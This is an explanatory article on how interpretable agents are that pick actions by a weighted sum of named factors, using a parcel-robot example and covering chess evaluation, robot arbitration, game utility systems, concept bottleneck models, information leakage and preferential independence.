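# Interpretability of agents that choose actions by a weighted sum of named factors

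## How an agent chooses by a weighted sum of named factors

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes in a situation and chooses an action, such as a delivery robot choosing a route, a chess program choosing a move, or a video game character choosing whether to attack or hide. A simple way to build an agent is to have it score every available action on a few named factors, multiply each score by a weight that represents how much the factor matters, add the results, and take the action with the highest total. Chess programmers had this idea by 1950, and robots and game characters have used much the same method since.

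The design appeals to people partly because it looks easy to understand. The factors have ordinary names, such as "progress", and anyone can redo the sum by hand. Researchers disagree about whether readable names and weights are enough to make an agent interpretable, which roughly means that the people who build, use or check it can understand it. The answer depends partly on why those people want to understand it.

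### The rule and a worked example

Each named quantity is a factor. In a situation *s*, the agent gives every available action *a* a score on each factor, written f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a) and so on up to fₙ(s, a). Each factor also has a weight, w₁ to wₙ. The total for an action is

total(s, a) = w₁·f₁(s, a) + w₂·f₂(s, a) + … + wₙ·fₙ(s, a)

and the agent takes the action with the largest total. A single product, weight times score, is that factor's contribution to the action's total.

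For example, a robot carrying parcels around an office building might reach a junction where it can take a short but crowded corridor, cross a longer, mostly empty atrium, or wait. It scores each option from 0 to 1 on progress towards the destination, clearance (free space around the robot) and energy saved, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. Each cell below gives the score and then the contribution.

| Option | Progress (weight 5) | Clearance (weight 3) | Energy saved (weight 2) | Total |
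| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 0.9 → 4.5 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Atrium | 0.6 → 3.0 | 0.9 → 2.7 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Wait | 0 → 0 | 1 → 3.0 | 1 → 2.0 | 5.0 |

The robot chooses the atrium by a tenth of a point. Waiting gets full marks on two factors because a stationary robot doesn't hit anyone and uses very little battery. It still loses because it makes no progress, and progress carries half the total weight.

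The robot's choice depends only on how the options' totals compare. Doubling all three weights gives totals of 13.2, 13.4 and 10.0, and the robot still crosses the atrium. Subtracting 0.1 from every option's clearance score doesn't change the choice either. The atrium's total of 6.7 is therefore neither a probability nor a grade.

The sum also lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. A tenth of the progress scale adds 0.5 to a total, and so does a sixth of the clearance scale, so the robot trades progress for clearance at that rate however crowded the route already is. When a trade-off would be unacceptable, a designer can add a veto rule that removes an action before the agent adds any scores. For example, a wheeled robot might reject every route that includes stairs, whatever its progress score.

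### Where engineers have used it

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, turned maxims that players already knew into a formula for scoring a position. A lead of one queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn costs 0.5, and each extra legal move adds 0.1. Shannon called the 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and offered the whole formula only as an illustration. The king counts 200, more than all the other terms could add up to, so the formula needs no separate veto rule for losing it.

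The simplest program built on this formula applies the parcel robot's rule to chess and plays whichever move leads to the position with the highest value. Shannon explained why such a program plays badly. If White has just captured a queen with a queen, the formula counts White as a queen ahead, although Black will recapture on the next move. So the program has to look ahead, assume that Black will choose the reply worst for White, and apply the formula only to positions where no exchange is under way. The factors still have names, but the score that decides the move now comes from a later position, so anyone checking it has to follow the search as well as the sum.

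Chess engines long used hand-written evaluation. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source engine, removed theirs in version 16.1 (2024) and switched entirely to neural networks. They measured a gain of up to 27 Elo rating points over the previous version, but they also changed the networks in that release, so the figure does not measure how much the readable factors had weakened the engine's play.

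Roboticists needed a way for several independently written programs to steer one vehicle. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes one developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation. Separate modules called behaviours each handle one concern, such as following the road, avoiding obstacles or reaching a goal. Each behaviour gives every possible steering command a vote between −1 and +1. A central program, the arbiter, multiplies the votes by the behaviours' weights, adds them up for each command and looks for the highest total. The behaviours vote on every command because averaging only their preferred commands could steer the vehicle into a tree when one behaviour prefers to pass it on the left and another on the right.

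The weights in DAMN did not need to be exact. The vehicle reached its goals without hitting anything when obstacle avoidance and goal seeking were weighted at 0.75 and 0.25, and also at 0.9 and 0.1. A higher-level program could change the weights during a mission, so a list of a DAMN robot's weights may be accurate for only part of that mission. DAMN chose speed by taking a minimum instead of a weighted sum. Each behaviour proposed the highest speed that met its own constraint, and the arbiter took the lowest of these.

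FORR ("FOr the Right Reasons"), which Susan Epstein developed at the City University of New York in the early 1990s, comes closest to treating the factors as reasons. Each of its components, called Advisors, is based on one rationale, such as "get closer to your destination", and gives a strength from 0 to 10 to each action it comments on. *Collaboration and Interdependence among Limitedly Rational Agents* (Epstein, 1995) describes two such programs: Hoyle, which learns board games, and Ariadne, which steers a simulated robot through mazes. Hoyle has 23 general Advisors. Seven of them run first, in a fixed order, and any of these may be able to choose the move alone or veto a move. If they don't settle the choice, the other 16 comment, and Hoyle chooses the move with the highest total strength.

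*Identifying the Right Reasons* (Epstein, 1994) uses a small example to show how weights can change the result of such a vote. One Advisor gives action 1 a strength of 6 and action 2 a strength of 8. A second gives action 1 a strength of 7, and a third gives action 3 a strength of 8. Action 1 wins with a total of 13. If the third Advisor has a weight of 2, action 3 wins with 16, even though the Advisors' comments are the same. Hoyle learns its weights separately for each game by comparing the Advisors' comments with an expert's moves.

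Epstein also said that such agents give explanations people understand. In one example, a maze move is good because it brings the robot closer to the goal, is a large step, and reaches somewhere new on this trip. SemaFORR, a later FORR navigator, produces sentences like this from its Advisors' scores.

The weighted sum may determine only part of an agent's behaviour. In *Applying FORR to human/multi-robot teams*, Epstein, Schneider and colleagues (2012) put FORR on physical robots for the first time, and the vote decided very little. Fixed-order rules and a route planner made each decision if they could. The voting Advisors, which were still under development, took over only when the robot had no plan.

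Video-game programmers call their version a utility system. In *The Sims* (2000), the game combines a character's current need for food or rest with a score for how well a nearby object would satisfy it, and the result influences what the character does next. In *Dual-Utility Reasoning*, Dill contrasts this graded scoring with finite state machines and behaviour trees, the common alternatives in games, which pick an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. A utility system also makes it easier to add a new behaviour, because the programmer writes scores that are compared with those of other behaviours and doesn't have to find the new behaviour's place in a long list of priorities.

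Game programmers often call the factors "considerations". In the tutorial *Utility systems*, a hungry character weighs the distance to some food against how good the food is. The usual first step is to map both onto a scale from 0 to 1 so that one formula can combine them. Lewis, in *Choosing Effective Utility-Based Considerations*, breaks down the decisions of characters in *Guild Wars 2: Heart of Thorns* into considerations in the same way. Some utility systems don't follow the rule given above, because they combine the mapped numbers differently or let the character choose partly at random. In *The Sims 3* (2009), a character who is doing badly is more likely to pick a low-scoring action, so the totals determine only the odds of each action for that character.

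### What people want from an interpretable agent

Someone who asks for an interpretable agent may want to know why it made a particular choice, predict its next choice, or change its behaviour in the way they intend. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose a visitor whose parcel came late asks why the robot crossed the atrium. The table shows that the atrium was behind on progress and slightly behind on energy, but its lead on clearance more than made up for both. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use "local interpretability" for knowing the reasons for a specific decision, and "global interpretability" for knowing the patterns that hold in general. They suggest that local interpretability matters when one decision needs a justification, and global interpretability when the aim is scientific understanding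 or detecting bias.

A porter who knows the weights and the new scores can predict what the robot will do when the corridor empties a little. If the corridor's clearance rises from 0.3 to 0.4, its total rises to 6.9, and the robot goes down the corridor. The porter could not work this out from hearing only that the robot "went for the clearer route". Simulatability is the usual word for how well a person can predict an agent's choice from a description of the agent and the situation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives it a strict form, in which a person should be able to take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton concludes that linear models, which include weighted sums, are not interpretable just by being linear, because nobody could step through a large enough one in reasonable time. The parcel robot's decision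 takes nine multiplications. A decision with sixteen factors and thirty legal moves, about the usual number of moves in a chess position, would take 480.

Researchers test prediction through forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, but the second term has two meanings. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, a person sees the input, the output and the explanation and says what would have to change for the output to become a different, desired one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) follows later usage, in which the person predicts what the system will do after somebody else has altered the input. A porter could pass the later test by redoing the sum with new scores, while the older test requires working backwards from the desired route.

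The third aim calls for something close to working backwards. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions that people would not otherwise have made. They are writing about neural networks, but the standard is easy to apply to a weighted sum. If the building's manager wants faster deliveries, raising the weight on progress from 5 to 5.5 puts the corridor ahead, 7.05 to 7.0. But the new weight applies at every junction in the building, so the robot will also squeeze past people in places the manager never considered. To change the behaviour knowingly, the manager must be able to predict those cases too.

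*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) links intervention to prediction in much the same way. It gives the example of a machine-translation system whose handling of gender fits two explanations. The system may be relying on the person's profession, or on gender directly. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, but they predict different behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and only that difference can show which one to act on.

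### Computed by a sum, or described by one

The weighted sum in the parcel robot's program determines its route, so changing a weight changes the totals and sometimes the route. An engineer could also record the choices of a robot that runs on a neural network and fit a sum with three weights that reproduces most of them. This fitted sum is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of cases in which it picks the same action as the network. Editing a weight in the surrogate changes the description of the robot but has no effect on the robot itself.

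Both approaches are common in research on agents that learn from rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works that aim for a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that people can read directly, and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy. Only four works in the first group and two in the second use equations of any kind. Decision trees and graphs are more common.

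Someone who has only watched an agent knows less about how it will choose than someone who has its weights. Weights of 2, 2 and 1 would also have sent the parcel robot across the atrium, with that route scoring 3.5 against 3.0 for either alternative. If the corridor's clearance rose to 0.4, those weights would still send the robot across the atrium, by 3.5 to 3.2, but its real weights would send it down the corridor. A longer record of choices would narrow the range of possible weights.

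Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved a similar result for a much wider class of agents, those that maximise some utility according to an internal model of the world. Even if that model is exactly right about the effects of the agent's decisions in the setting where people have observed it, the observations only partly determine what the agent will do in a new setting. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and two different internal models fit everything observers have seen. If the patients also receive a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the first treatment is better according to one model and the second is better according to the other. In other cases, observers can at least rule out some decisions. If an agent does choose by a weighted sum, observers can read the weights from its program instead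 of guessing them, but they still need the factor scores in the new setting to predict its choice.

A reader can follow the weighted sum without understanding the factors behind those scores. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which excludes models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's scheme and counts its linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight show what a feature contributes, but this doesn't establish that anyone can understand the feature itself. In the parcel robot, the "progress" column in the table would look the same whether it held the number of metres covered divided by the number remaining or the output of a neural network that somebody labelled "progress".

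One of DAMN's road-following behaviours was ALVINN, a neural network that took in camera images and scored the possible steering commands. The arbiter's sum was still easy to follow with ALVINN included, and an engineer could read off exactly how far the road-following votes had pulled the vehicle to the left. But the sum did not show how the network had derived those votes from the image. A surrogate can have the opposite problem, with factors that are easy to understand but a sum that the robot never computes.

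## Choosing the factors and checking what they measure

Calling a factor "clearance" implies that its score rises and falls only with the free space around the robot. Whether that is true depends on how the agent gets the score. It can come from a formula written by a designer, a neural network trained on examples that people have labelled, or a language model.

### Where the scores come from

A factor computed by a formula from sensor readings is the easiest kind to check. The parcel robot's clearance could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, divided by three metres and capped at 1. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, built factors this way for CartPole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They split the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity at two or four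 thresholds each, which gave 12 yes-or-no factors. The name of such a factor means whatever the formula computes, but it can still mislead. For example, a clearance factor that relies on a laser scanner at ankle height doesn't register table tops, though an engineer can work that out from the code and the scanner's position.

Nobody can write a formula that computes "this person is about to step sideways" from camera pixels, so the usual approach is to collect images, have people label them, and train a network to predict the labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes the standard design. A network *g* turns the input *x* into scores for a list of named concepts, this literature's word for factors. A function *f* then turns the scores into the final answer, so the whole model is f(g(x)). In one application, *x* is an X-ray, one of the concepts is "bone spurs", and the answer is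 the severity of arthritis. If *f* is a weighted sum, the model has the same form as the parcel robot's rule, but with learned factors.

A learned factor's name means roughly "whatever *g* responds to that lets it match the labels", which may be broader than the name suggests. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained such models on bird photographs and mapped which pixels influenced each score. The "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They added that the mapping methods may not suit these models, so the maps alone are weak evidence.

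Labeling also takes a lot of work, since a list of 50 factors needs 50 labels for every example. Designers therefore often hand the work to a language model, which can write the list of factors, label the training examples, or score each factor itself whenever the agent acts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes "typed decision models", in which a developer writes fixed questions and a rule that maps the answers to an action, and a language model answers the questions. The factor's name is now part of the model's input, so the word "safe" in a question affects the score. But the score depends on how that model uses the word, and may change when somebody rewords the question or switches to a newer model.

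### Choosing a small set

Every extra factor makes the sum harder to follow and adds another score that can be wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to check Sudoku boards through 27 factors, one for each row, column and block. When they lowered the image resolution, each factor became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong factor rose from a quarter to more than half. But an agent with too few factors can't tell apart situations that call for different actions.

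Raman and colleagues turn this trade-off into an optimisation problem. They start from Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy, with later rewards counting for less. The Q-distance between two states is the largest gap between their Q-values for any one action:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

At least one of the chosen factors should differ between the two states if the distance is large, but whether the agent can tell them apart hardly matters when the distance is near zero.

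One toy example has four positions in a ring. The agent earns 1 for each step on position 1 or 3 and nothing on 2 or 4, and it can move left, move right or stay. Suppose it may use only one factor. With "is the position even?", it can stay on odd positions and leave even ones, and it scores 9.5. With "is the position divisible by 3?", positions 1, 2 and 4 look identical, so it can't stay on 1 and leave 2, and it scores 9.1.

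The algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary agent without named factors and estimate its Q-values.
2. Record the states it visits, merging any on which all the candidate factors agree.
3. Compute the Q-distance for every pair of states.
4. Have an optimisation solver pick at most *k* factors. The solver minimises the total Q-distance of the pairs that the picked factors fail to separate. It also has to separate a set share of the pairs in which the agent takes different actions (75% in the main experiments).

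Let ε be the largest Q-distance between any two states that the chosen factors fail to separate. The guarantee is that the best policy using only those factors loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value, where γ is the discount on each later step. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 20,000 times ε, which is too loose to certify most real agents. Raman and colleagues also prove that DRS finds the smallest possible ε for *k* factors, but the proof is for a version that drops the 75% rule and constrains the order in which the solver separates pairs. In their experiments they kept the rule and left out the constraint, because the constraint made the agents worse, so this second guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

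DRS still did well in most tests. Each selection method kept a quarter of the candidate factors in five environments. When the factors had no prediction errors, DRS beat the best of three simpler methods by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world with a locked door, and 5% in the video game Boxing, but it did badly in Pong. In the grid world, it consistently picked factors for the direction the agent was facing, which two of the simpler methods missed. When a network predicted the factors, DRS or a variant that allows for prediction errors was best or close to best in all four environments tested. Selection took under ten minutes even for Pong, which had 228 candidate factors.

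The accuracy of the factors matters as well as their selection. In CartPole, agents with only two factors never scored above 38 out of 100, and agents whose factors were 85% accurate never scored above 43. With three factors at 95% accuracy, agents reached 77.

DRS doesn't check whether the candidate factors' names are accurate. In these experiments, a neural network chose the action from the selected factors, so a set that separates the right states may still not work in any weighted sum. DRS also needs a trained agent to start from, though in the grid world a barely trained one was enough.

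### Deciding which labels to buy

Once the list is fixed, somebody has to label examples, and some labels teach a network more than others. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, studied this for a reward model, a program that scores a language model's responses so that training can favour the better ones. Theirs scores a response *y* to a prompt *x* on ten qualities and adds them up:

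reward(x, y) = w₁(x)·c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)·c₁₀(x, y)

The qualities are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Picking the response with the higher reward follows the same rule as the parcel robot, applied to responses instead of routes. The weights depend on the prompt, so honesty can count for more in one conversation than in another.

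A label in this system answers a question such as "which of these two responses is more honest?" The language model GPT-4o supplied the answers, so "honesty" here means GPT-4o's judgement of honesty. Each pair of responses could have ten such labels. To decide which to buy, Laguna and colleagues estimated each label's expected information gain, which is how much it should reduce the model's uncertainty. The gain is high when several versions of the model fit the data so far, and each makes a confident prediction, but they disagree with one another. It is low when they all agree that the comparison is a toss-up. (The published formula subtracts its two terms in the wrong order, so anyone who reimplements it should flip the sign.)

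Collecting labels this way raised accuracy on the ten qualities faster than collecting them at random, over five runs. Collecting labels where the predicted scores were most uncertain made no clear difference. But the model picked the preferred response about as accurately whichever labels Laguna and colleagues collected, so the totals were about equally good even when the scores matched their names less well. The researchers train the scores and the final preference together, which can make the total accurate by changing what the factors measure.

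### How extra information gets into a score

Leakage is information carried by a learned factor that is not part of what its name says. Suppose engineers want the parcel robot to choose routes as experienced porters do. They label each route "clear" or "not clear" and train the clearance network jointly with the choice of route, which means minimising

error on the choice + λ × error on the factor labels

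where λ sets how much the labels matter. Porters avoid wet floors, but the robot has no factor for wet floors. On a dry day the atrium has a clearance of 0.9 and beats the corridor by 6.7 to 6.6. On a wet day the porters take the corridor, and training can make the robot do the same by pushing the atrium's clearance down to 0.8. Its total drops to 6.4 and the corridor wins. A score of 0.8 still counts as "clear", so the measured accuracy of the factor doesn't change. If λ is small, the shift costs almost nothing and the error on the choice falls. But anyone who reads the scores will now conclude that the atrium was more crowded that day, which is false.

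Margeloiu and colleagues found this in models that grade arthritis from X-rays. They gave each model only one of the ten available named factors and, for comparison, fitted a predictor that received that factor's true value. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 on the severity grade, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictors with the true value. If the learned scores had measured only their named factors, the true values should have been at least as useful, so the scores must have contained other information about the X-ray.

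Leakage can persist even when the designer trains in stages, fitting the factor network to its labels and freezing it before fitting the choice, so that the choice can't influence the scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network in stages with just two factors, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both factors was "no" for every image, so they should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. The final stage still classified 69% of images correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The scores are probabilities, and an image that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher "is a 4" score than one that looks nothing like a 4. Those small differences carry information about which digit the image shows.

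Leakage gets worse when the list of factors is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the model had factors for only two. Given the true values of those two, an ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two factor scores also contained information about the missing fact. Adding an unnamed score for the missing fact didn't reliably keep that information out of the named ones.

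These results weaken one check that people have used on agents. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared joint training with training in stages for agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen. Both methods earned about the same reward, and the paper takes this as reassurance that joint training wasn't exploiting the factor scores. But if training in stages also leaks information through the scores, equal reward doesn't rule out leakage. Raman and colleagues also trained in stages and deliberately passed unrounded scores to the agent to preserve information, so their agents could have used leaked information too.

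### Measuring leakage

Factor accuracy is a poor measure of leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two models trained on images of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted every factor and every final answer correctly. They differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. When the researchers replaced the predicted factors with their true values, the first model lost no accuracy and the second lost 67 percentage points. The second model's predicted factors were already correct when rounded, so it must have been relying on the decimals.

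They propose two measures. The first is how much more information a factor's score gives about the final answer than the factor's true value does. The second is how much more information the scores give about each other than the true values do. On eight datasets, the first measure correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when given true values.

Other researchers use simpler measures of leakage, which catch different cases. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given only the true factors, so it misses leakage in any model that stays below that ceiling. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much more information about the answer the unrounded scores contain than the rounded ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question,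 are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) begins with the factors least related to the answer and checks whether their learned scores predict the answer better than their true values do.

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: too small a λ, scores that are finer-grained than the labels, an incomplete list of factors, and a final stage of the wrong form. The last cause matters especially for weighted sums, because if the right choice depends on a combination of factors that no sum can express, joint training can lower the loss by encoding that combination in the scores.

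### Removing leakage or living with it

The crudest remedy for leakage is to round every score to yes or no and to fit the final stage on true values instead of predicted ones. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models built this way. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of rounded factors could reveal a surprising amount about the input, even when the factors had no meaning. Rounding also discards the differences in degree that a weighted sum trades off. For example, the parcel robot's progress scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would both become 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an improvised form of a more general technique, the information bottleneck, which keeps the information in a score about its own factor and compresses the rest.

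Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that removing leakage is often the wrong goal, because real lists of factors are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. A leak-free model that used 22 named factors to tell apart 200 bird species was 47.6% accurate, while a model with the same factors plus 500 unnamed scores was 73.3% accurate. The two models also gave their largest weights to mostly the same factors. On average, they shared 4.3 of their top five factors for each species, compared with about 4.5 for two leak-free models trained from different random starts.

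During training, the model also had to give the right answer when every named factor was set to its true value, which kept the 500 unnamed scores from dominating. Without this requirement, the overlap in the top five dropped to 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model explains its answers at least as well as the leak-free one and is far more accurate, so there is little reason to prefer the leak-free one.

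Neither model can fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, because the 22 factors don't contain the reason. But the leak-free model's answers, right or wrong, follow entirely from those factors, unlike the leaky model's. Losing this property is a real loss for an agent whose choices people have to audit. A designer who accepts the loss can at least show the total contribution of the unnamed scores as an extra row in the table, labeled "other", so that readers can see how much of the choice the named factors leave out.

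The newest evidence also shows that correcting only some of such a model's factors can make it less accurate. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out that a person will usually correct a few factors, not all of them. They tested bird classifiers on 80 different lists of 50 factors, correcting the factors one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's addition to the training, correcting all 50 factors helped slightly on average, but 91.2% of the orders passed through a point at which the model did worse than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error. This cut the share of such orders to 51.4% and reduced the average worst harm by 93%, leaving it very small. The models still classified about 78% of the birds correctly.

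They found more harm when the list of factors left out more of what mattered. Correcting only some of the scores can also do harm in a plain weighted sum with no leakage, because two errors may cancel each other. Suppose the parcel robot scores the corridor's clearance at 0.5 instead of 0.3 and its energy saving at 0.3 instead of 0.6. The first error adds 0.6 to the corridor's total and the second subtracts 0.6, so the total is still 6.6 and the robot correctly takes the atrium. If somebody corrects only the energy score, the corridor's total rises to 7.2 and the robot takes the wrong route.

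### Testing a factor

The easiest test is accuracy on labels that the network did not see in training, and a factor that fails it needs no further testing. Each factor needs its own accuracy figure, because an average can hide errors on the factor that matters. Skirzyński and colleagues show this with pictures of cartoon robots, whose body parts determine which of two types they are under a rule the researchers control. They had a language model and a simulated expert correct a classifier's factors. Both were correct about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model was guessing whether each robot had knees, the factor that most often needed correcting.

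Accuracy should also be checked in unfamiliar situations. The cartoon robots have ten kinds of feet, five pointed and five flat, and the feet affect a robot's type only by being pointed or flat. In one experiment, the training pictures showed only six kinds, and the factors were ones a person might list after seeing those pictures, including one for each kind of foot. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had feet of a new kind. All six foot factors were correctly "no" for these robots, so the classifier had no information about whether their feet were pointed. Even with every factor corrected, it classified 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the others. The factors were accurate but no longer covered what mattered, and a test on familiar pictures would not have shown this.

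The most demanding test is intervention, which means setting a factor by hand and checking whether the choice changes as the factor's name implies. One version supplies the factors' true values and checks whether the choices improve. Skirzyński and colleagues did this with five lists of factors for the cartoon robots. The table gives the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model.

| Source of the factors | Before correction | With true values |
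| --- | --- | --- |
| The parts that determine the type | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| A person's list, made from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by an image-recognition model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by an image-recognition model | 74.2% | 68.4% |

For the three automated lists, replacing the classifier's factor scores with the true values lowered its accuracy. To find out why, the researchers rounded each of the classifier's own scores to yes or no, without correcting any errors. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, which showed that the classifier had been relying on leakage, the extra information carried in the decimals. The rounding test needs no extra factor labels, so it is easy to run on any agent whose factors are meant to be yes or no.

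Overriding a score and checking whether the choice changes reveals less than it may seem to. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a small board and used a standard clustering method to sort the positions they met into 64 groups. A second network then chose each move from the group number alone. Pravetz assigned each of 500 positions to five wrong groups in turn, and the move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 overrides. This shows that the groups have a causal effect on the moves, but some effect was to be expected because the second network had no other information about the position.

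Each of these groups selects a move through a network instead of adding a term to a weighted sum. The groups have only numbers, such as C16, and no names. When Pravetz replaced the agent's moves in C16 with random ones, its win rate dropped from 100% to 51.8%, so C16 clearly matters. But these results would be the same whether someone called C16 "defend the corner" or "attack the centre", so a causal effect doesn't prove a name correct. The groups also shifted considerably when Pravetz reran the clustering from a different random start, so a name that fitted C16 in one run might not fit any group in the next.

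In a weighted sum, overriding a score is even less informative. Raising the parcel robot's clearance score by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the total whatever the clearance network measures, because the weight is 3. To test whether the factor's name is accurate, an engineer has to change the robot's surroundings, or the camera image, and watch the score. Putting chairs in the atrium should lower the atrium's clearance score but not change its progress score. Wetting the floor should not change the clearance score, and if the score drops, the factor is measuring something besides free space.

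## Deciding whether the factors can be added

Accurate scores can still lead to bad choices if they shouldn't be added. In a weighted sum, a gain on one factor is worth the same whatever the levels of the other factors. When people want its worth to depend on those levels, no set of weights will make the agent choose as they want.

### Testing for independence

Decision analysts, who build scoring formulas for choices with conflicting aims, look for a condition called preferential independence. It is best known from Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975), the manuscript of a standard textbook. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) defines a group of factors as preferentially independent if people's ranking of options that differ only on that group stays the same whatever levels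 the options share on the other factors. If this holds for every possible group, the factors are mutually preferentially independent.

With three or more factors, as Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mutual preferential independence is what it takes for a formula of this kind to reproduce people's ranking:

total = w₁·v₁(x₁) + … + wₙ·vₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the raw level of a factor, such as metres of free space, and vᵢ is a scale, possibly curved, that turns the level into a score from 0 to 1. The theorem also has technical conditions, which Bouyssou and Pirlot list in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*. The main ones are that people can rank any two options and never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that levels vary finely enough for a change on one factor to match a change on another exactly.

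One way to test the parcel robot is to ask the building's manager to choose between two imaginary routes that use the same energy, one with the corridor's progress and clearance and the other with the atrium's. Those two factors contribute 5.4 to the corridor route's total and 5.7 to the atrium route's. The manager may well choose the atrium route when the battery is full and the corridor route when it has 4% left, because a robot that runs out of charge halfway across the atrium delivers nothing. If so, the trade-off between progress and clearance depends on the charge, and no fixed weights give both answers. Adding charge as a fourth factor doesn't help, because both routes start with the same charge and so their totals rise by the same amount.

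Failures like this are common. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a diner who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no score for the wine alone can be right. They also report that many analysts blame such failures on badly chosen factors. The robot's designer could add a factor for the chance of arriving before the battery runs out. With a full battery, both routes score 1 on it. At 4%, the corridor might score 0.9 and the atrium 0.5, because the corridor is shorter. If the new factor has a weight of 2, the corridor then wins by 7.2 to 6.7, and a plain sum matches both of the manager's answers. Where a better factor exists, adding it is the repair that makes the least extra work for the reader, who has only one more row of the table to read.

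Independence is not enough when factors have only a few levels, such as low, medium and high. Bouyssou and Pirlot show this with two factors, one with levels *a*, *b* and *c* and the other with levels *d*, *e* and *f*. Somebody ranks the nine combinations like this, from best to worst:

ad, bd, ae, af, be, cd, ce, bf, cf

The ranking passes the independence test because *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c* whatever the other level is, and likewise for *d*, *e* and *f*. But no scores can reproduce it. Since *af* beats *be* and *be* beats *cd*, *af* must have a higher total than *cd*. The ranking also puts *ce* above *bf* and *bd* above *ae*. Adding these two inequalities and cancelling the scores that appear on both sides gives *cd* the higher total, which is a contradiction. A designer can check for such conflicts by computer, writing each preference as an inequality between unknown scores and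 using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find out whether any scores satisfy them all.

Even when suitable scales exist, designers can get them wrong. They usually set the scale for each factor separately, by asking questions such as "which clearance is halfway between the worst and the best?" Smith and Dyer point out that this shortcut also requires difference independence, which means that people judge an improvement on one factor to be equally large whatever the levels of the others. In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a term for consumption. These preferences are mutually preferentially independent, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If asked for the midpoint of a quality scale from 0.2 to 1, the person would naturally say 0.6. But the sum requires a logarithmic scale,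 whose midpoint is about 0.45. An analyst who builds the sum around 0.6 gets a formula that can rank lives in the wrong order.

The parcel robot probably fails this condition as well. Going from 0.3 to 0.9 on clearance matters a lot when the robot is driving past people and hardly at all when it is standing still. Yet waiting gets 3.0 points for clearance, more than the atrium does.

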